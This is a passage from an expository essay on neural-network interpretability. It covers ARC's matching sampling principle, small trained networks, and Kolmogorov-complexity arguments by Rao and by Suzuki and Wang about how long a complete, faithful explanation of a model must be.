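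The advantage was greatest for rare events. In one experiment, the final neuron signalled only if its input exceeded 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling that few times is less accurate at such probabilities than always guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current software often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

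Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) state in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the method breaks down as networks get deeper, and they offer at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expect the best one to be mechanistic.

### Small trained networks

Random networks don't do anything useful, so explaining networks that have learned a task is the harder test. The networks in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one the Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

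| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full, at about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The 10-parameter network takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to find the smaller. Its choice depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients whose values differ across six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, so the network fails only when the two numbers are extremely close. From this, the Center calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

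Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters takes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions takes 4, and finding that they nearly match in the other two takes about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly as much optimisation as training needed to select the network, so the Center considers its understanding complete. The approach doesn't extend to much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, the Center had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its accuracy estimate took roughly as much computation as sampling would.

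The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and the Center worked out what five of them do. Most of the five track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving one number out. The Center used this idea to build a network by hand that finds the second-largest number 99% of the time, which is better than the trained network. This shows how a network could do the task, but most of the trained network's other neurons have dense connections that the Center has not explained, and the small errors in its approximations grow as it considers more complicated neurons. The Center would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling at estimating this network's accuracy.

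### What "mechanistic" means

The principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has formally defined. Winer (2026) concedes this in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* and offers a working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to a network's parts as well as to the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The Center says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Those opinions may be enough for people who share them, but relying on them makes the principle hard for outsiders to prove or refute.

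The Center tried to replace the word "mechanistic" with a purely mathematical condition. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N after N runs, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. The Center conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. If so, researchers could have searched for estimators with a finite total without defining "mechanistic". The Center found several, including one for random logical formulas.

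In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which makes the original one very likely false. The proposed replacement had another flaw, since some refined sampling methods have a finite total without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues stress that the counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. They consider it a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal definition of "mechanistic".

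### Explanations that nobody can read

Even if the principle is true, the explanations may be useless to people. The Center expects π to be as large and incomprehensible as the network in some cases, but says people don't have to read π because the estimator takes it as input. The Center's aim is "full, algorithmic understanding" rather than the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. It suggests that "interpretability" may be the wrong name for its work.

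This reply is adequate for someone who wants a number, such as the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, but less helpful to a refused loan applicant who wants a reason. The Center hopes to have a machine write something like Railton's ideal text and answer questions from it, but only questions whose answers are averages. A "why" question would have to become a series of numerical ones, such as how much the refusal rate would fall if low earners asked for smaller loans.

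A critic quoted on the page of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* likes ARC's ideas but would prefer a more modest programme. The critic wants researchers to use the ideas to check the assumptions behind existing methods, rather than as the foundation of a universal theory of interpretability.

### Finding explanations of trained networks

A guarantee that a good explanation exists doesn't help anyone find it. The Center therefore has a second form of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and builds up π as the network changes. The algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, it would double the cost of producing a model, an increase the Center considers small if it avoids a catastrophe.

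The Center compares this plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the results for random networks are part of the base case. The missing step is to update π after each change in the weights. The existing algorithm can ignore most high-order cumulants because they are small in wide random networks, but training can make particular ones important, and π would have to identify them. So far, the Center has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

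Observing the training process also makes it possible to explain results that are due to luck. Suppose someone generates thousands of random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average may be high purely by luck, with nothing in the network's structure to explain it. An algorithm that tracks the selection can record that the network is unusually lucky, but G has to use this claim without being able to check it. The Center accepts such explanations because its guarantee concerns accuracy on average over many training runs. An outside auditor who receives a finished network and its explanation would have more reason to worry, since a false explanation could produce a false estimate.

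Another difficulty is that the results for random networks assume inputs from a known mathematical distribution, whereas a hospital has only records of past patients to indicate what future ones will be like. The Center suggests using a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, and treating the two networks as one. But the second network would have learned from the records, so G would also need an explanation of that network, including any facts it had memorised.

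Wu and colleagues call their general conjecture "bold" and illustrate it with two chess-playing networks. If the conjecture is right, one could estimate how often one network would beat the other without having them play a game, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

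## Whether a complete explanation could be short enough to read

The Alignment Research Center accepts that some of its explanations may be as large as the networks they describe. Other researchers have tried to prove that a complete explanation of a capable model must be long, if "complete" means it reproduces everything the model does. Their proofs measure length in a way that barely depends on the language used to write the explanation.

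### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program for it needs only an instruction to print a 1 and the number of repetitions, and that number takes about 14 bits. A short program can also print the digits of π forever, even though they look random. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far more long strings than short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand such records can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

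Functions have a complexity too. The medical network that issues a warning whenever a patient has a fever might have a million parameters, but a one-line program does the same thing. The function's complexity is the length of that line, however large the network is.

Switching to another programming language changes every object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A more serious problem is that no program can calculate complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a billion bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. Anyone who finds a shorter program learns the complexity is lower than they thought, but usually can't tell whether a still shorter one exists.

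### Why an error-free explanation can't be simpler than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to explanations. It treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. An explanation counts as interpretable if its complexity K(g) is at most k, a limit representing how much a person can take in. The central result is that any explanation with complexity below K(f), the complexity of the model itself, gives a different output from the model on at least one input.

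If g and f agree on every input, they are the same function, so they have the same shortest program. The result follows almost immediately from the definitions, but its practical importance depends on how well those definitions fit real models and explanations.

Rao concludes that nobody can perfectly explain a model with anything simpler than the model itself. This is true only if "the model" means the shortest program that behaves the same way, whose length is K(f), rather than the network itself. The medical network, for example, has a perfect explanation that is vastly simpler than its weights. Showing that a particular network has no short explanation would require showing that its function has no short program, which the theorem doesn't do.

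The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model. An explanation of a lending model could be wrong about only one applicant in a billion. Rao sometimes calls the error of a much simpler explanation substantial, but that claim needs a further argument about the particular model.

Finally, a short program can be impossible to follow. A few dozen lines of code could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. By Rao's definition, this program is an interpretable explanation of a perfect player, yet nobody could use it to predict even the first move, because the search would never finish in practice. This doesn't affect the impossibility argument, which depends only on a readable explanation having to be short. But finding a short program wouldn't settle whether people could understand the model.

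### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, link the length of an explanation to what the model has to do. They argue that four conditions can't all hold at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

They replace each condition with something measurable. They measure performance by log-perplexity, which is log(1/p) for an output to which the model gives probability p. This is the surprise of the previous section, and it is low for the true outputs if the model is good. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpretation function, can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. For interpretability, they require only that the explanation be short. They measure the complexity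 of the environment by C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the true output y from the input x.

The inequality states that the expected log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the expected complexity of the outputs, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[L|e_X|+2\log(L|e_X|+1)\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y\mid X)\bigr]+c.$$

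Here Q(Y | X) is the probability the model gives to the true output, and e_X is a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with input X. |e_X| is the explanation's length in characters, and L is the largest number of bits a character takes. The constant c is the same for every model and input. It is negative in the proof, which weakens the requirement.

The proof turns the explanation into a program for the output. The possible outputs divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as its output's probability. Any point inside a segment identifies that segment's output. Specifying a point in a segment of length p takes about log(1/p) bits, so an output with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 10. Someone with the explanation can calculate the probabilities, reconstruct the line and see which output's segment contains the point. The explanation and the code for the point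 therefore form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

### Why they don't measure the complexity of the distribution

A more obvious measure of the environment would be the complexity of P, the true distribution of outputs. An explanation shorter than that can't describe P exactly, so the model it describes can't perform perfectly. Suzuki and Wang reject this measure because such a model can still come arbitrarily close to perfect.

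Their example starts with a simple distribution Q over infinitely many outputs. They choose one output that takes an extremely long program to produce, raise its probability by a tiny amount and lower another's by the same amount. The new distribution P is extremely complex, because comparing P with Q reveals the chosen output, so a short description of P would give a short program for producing it. Yet a model that follows Q has a short explanation and performs almost exactly as well as one that follows P.

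The example also shows that giving up a little faithfulness can make an explanation much shorter. If P is the model's own behaviour, a completely faithful explanation has to be enormous because of one tiny shift in probability, while the short description of Q is right about nearly everything.

### When a complex environment requires a long explanation

Suzuki and Wang call an environment complex when the expected complexity of its outputs is large. Three invented environments show that this alone doesn't make the explanation long. Each produces strings of 1,000 bits, and the figures leave out the constant and logarithmic terms.

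| Output | Complexity | Log-perplexity of the best model | Shortest explanation the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ones | Near 0 | 0 | Near 0 |
| 1,000 new coin tosses each time | About 1,000 | 1,000 | Near 0 |
| The same random string each time | About 1,000 | 0 | About 1,000 |

The coin tosses are as complex as outputs of that length can be, but "every string is equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best possible model. The third environment requires a long explanation because the model has to contain the string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) make the same distinction in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A source with only two possible messages has at most one bit of entropy (its average unpredictability), even if both messages are extremely complex.

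*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) sets out a classical theorem that the expected complexity of an output from a computable distribution P is at least the entropy of P, and at most the entropy plus K(P), up to a constant. No model's expected log-perplexity can be lower than the entropy, so the expected complexity exceeds the expected log-perplexity by at most K(P), up to the same constant. K(P) is the length of the shortest description of P, so when P is the environment's distribution, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that description. Because the entropy cancels in the subtraction, unpredictability doesn't add to the required length, and only the facts and rules that a model must encode do.

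Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that log-perplexity might account for all the complexity. They respond with an environment like the third one, where the gap can be arbitrarily large. This shows that a gap is possible, but not how large it is for ordinary language, where some complexity comes from facts and some from free choices of wording.

Using perplexity also makes "good performance" a stricter standard than it sounds. A chatbot that always words a correct answer the same way gives almost no probability to the other wordings people would have used, so it scores very badly on perplexity even though its users might be satisfied. A system that has to be right, but doesn't have to imitate the full variety of human replies, could escape the inequality without being less useful.

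### How many bits the inequality requires

Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone who read day and night for a year, at 238 words a minute, would get through about 4 billion bits of text. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, usually takes up 16 billion bits, or four years of such reading. People can memorise far less than they can read. The record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits.

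These figures show that nobody can read a model's weights, but the inequality doesn't necessarily require an explanation anywhere near that long. An output can't be much more complex than its own length, since a program can always print it. At the same rate of 4.6 characters a word and 7 bits a character, a 500-word reply has about 16,000 bits. For one input, the inequality therefore requires no more than about 16,000 bits of explanation, which is roughly the length of the reply itself and would take two minutes to read.

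Even this may claim too much, because of the constant in the inequality. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic": its results are meaningful for how complexity grows with length, but not for the complexity of a single string. The constant includes the length of the interpretation function, which has to turn an explanation into exact probabilities. If people write their explanations in ordinary English, the function has to interpret English and may take billions of bits. The constant would then be far larger than 16,000 bits, and the inequality would place no constraint on the explanation of a single reply.

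A real explanation could still be much longer than this minimum, but the extra length would come from having to give the probability of every possible reply, not from the inequality.

The requirement becomes much stronger for an explanation of the whole model. Suzuki and Wang note only that such an explanation must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input. Treating a long list of questions as a single input, and the list of answers as a single output, gives a stronger bound from their theorem. Suppose a model has learned a million unrelated facts, each of which picks out one answer from about a million possibilities. Each fact takes 20 bits, so the list of answers has a complexity of about 20 million bits. If the model answers almost perfectly, its log-perplexity is close to zero, and the explanation has to supply nearly all of those bits. Reading it at the rate above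 would take about 43 hours, or five years with a billion such facts.

This version still has the constant, but the list can be long enough to outweigh it. This version is good evidence that nobody could read a complete account of a very knowledgeable model, since the account would have to include an encyclopaedia's worth of facts. It is much weaker evidence about a lending model with twelve features, or about how a language model reasons apart from the facts it has stored. Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a practical environment. They hypothesise that no short program can generate good text, and their support is that no program did so before large models existed.

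### Reading an explanation in parts

People use many texts that they never read from beginning to end, such as encyclopaedias, legal codes and repair manuals. Suzuki and Wang consider a related objection, that a long explanation could be easy to understand if it is regular. They reply that their theorem already covers this case, because a million repetitions of "01" has a short equivalent. This answers that objection well, but an encyclopaedia has no short equivalent, and it is useful because each question needs only a few of its pages.

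Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain how complexity theory divides the shortest description of an object into a structural part, which contains its regularities, and a random part, which contains the details that follow no pattern. In a complete explanation of a language model, the structural part might include rules of grammar and ways of solving problems, and the random part might include which city is the capital of which country. A person could read the structural part and look up the rest. But nobody knows how large the structural part of a real model is, and it might also be too long to read.

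Looking things up works better for some questions than for others. Someone who wants to know why a model refused one applicant may need only the entries on her income and her loan. But to find out whether *any* input would make a model help with an attack, they would have to check every part and the ways the parts combine, because an index covers only what someone has already listed.

A machine could do that search whether the explanation would take a person two minutes or five years to read. But if no person has to read the explanation, the published code and weights of an open model already meet Suzuki and Wang's definition, since a program can calculate every probability from them. The obstacle then shifts from length to the computation needed to get answers, which the matching sampling principle is meant to limit.

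### Whether anyone needs every output

A completely faithful explanation must match the model's exact probability for every reply to every possible input, including random strings that nobody will ever type. A refused applicant and a doctor who wants to know when to distrust a diagnosis don't need this. If a chatbot says "No" with probability 0.61 and the explanation gives 0.60, the explanation isn't completely faithful, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

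A stricter standard has some justification, because nobody knows in advance which outputs will matter, and an explanation that matches the model well on average can miss a disastrous exception, as a surrogate can. But this justifies requiring accuracy only about disastrous outputs. An explanation could leave out which capital the model gives for each country and still describe correctly what the model does when someone asks for a dangerous recipe.

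How much length this saves depends on the model. In Suzuki and Wang's example with the tiny shift in probability, the explanation can lose nearly all of its length and almost none of its accuracy. With a million unrelated facts, leaving out a tenth shortens the explanation by only a tenth. Suzuki and Wang list limits on partly faithful explanations as future work, and such limits would be more relevant to practice than the present theorem.

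### Explaining less, or giving up readability

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and that regulators should assume explanations are never completely faithful. They make an exception where a simpler surrogate can replace the model, because the surrogate's explanation can then be complete.

Rao makes this approach more precise. For each purpose, someone specifies which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable, what kind of explanation is acceptable and how complex it may be. A bank's regulator might ask for a list of at most ten rules that predicts 99% of decisions about low earners. Such a request may be impossible to meet for a particular model, but anyone with access to the model can try and measure the result, which they can't do with a demand for "full explainability".

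Rao also suggests that some existing laws may require the impossible. For example, Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires that users be able to interpret the output of a high-risk system. Rao thinks this may conflict with the need for accuracy. But the theorem doesn't show a contradiction, because people can interpret an output without a perfect copy of the system that produced it.

Rao describes two other options. One is to limit certain uses to models simple enough to explain in full, which is realistic for many lending decisions but not for a general chatbot. The other is to stop requiring that people can understand the explanation, and to look for a standard that still works as models grow. The Alignment Research Center has chosen the second option.

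If an explanation covers only what matters, the person affected can read it and argue with it. But someone has to decide what matters, and may overlook the behaviour that later causes harm. An explanation meant for machines to read can cover behaviour nobody thought to ask about, but people then have to trust the machine's answers.

The two approaches can also be combined. A person can read a short rule about one kind of case while a machine uses the full weights to check that the rule has no exceptions. The solvers that compute abductive explanations already do this kind of check for small networks.
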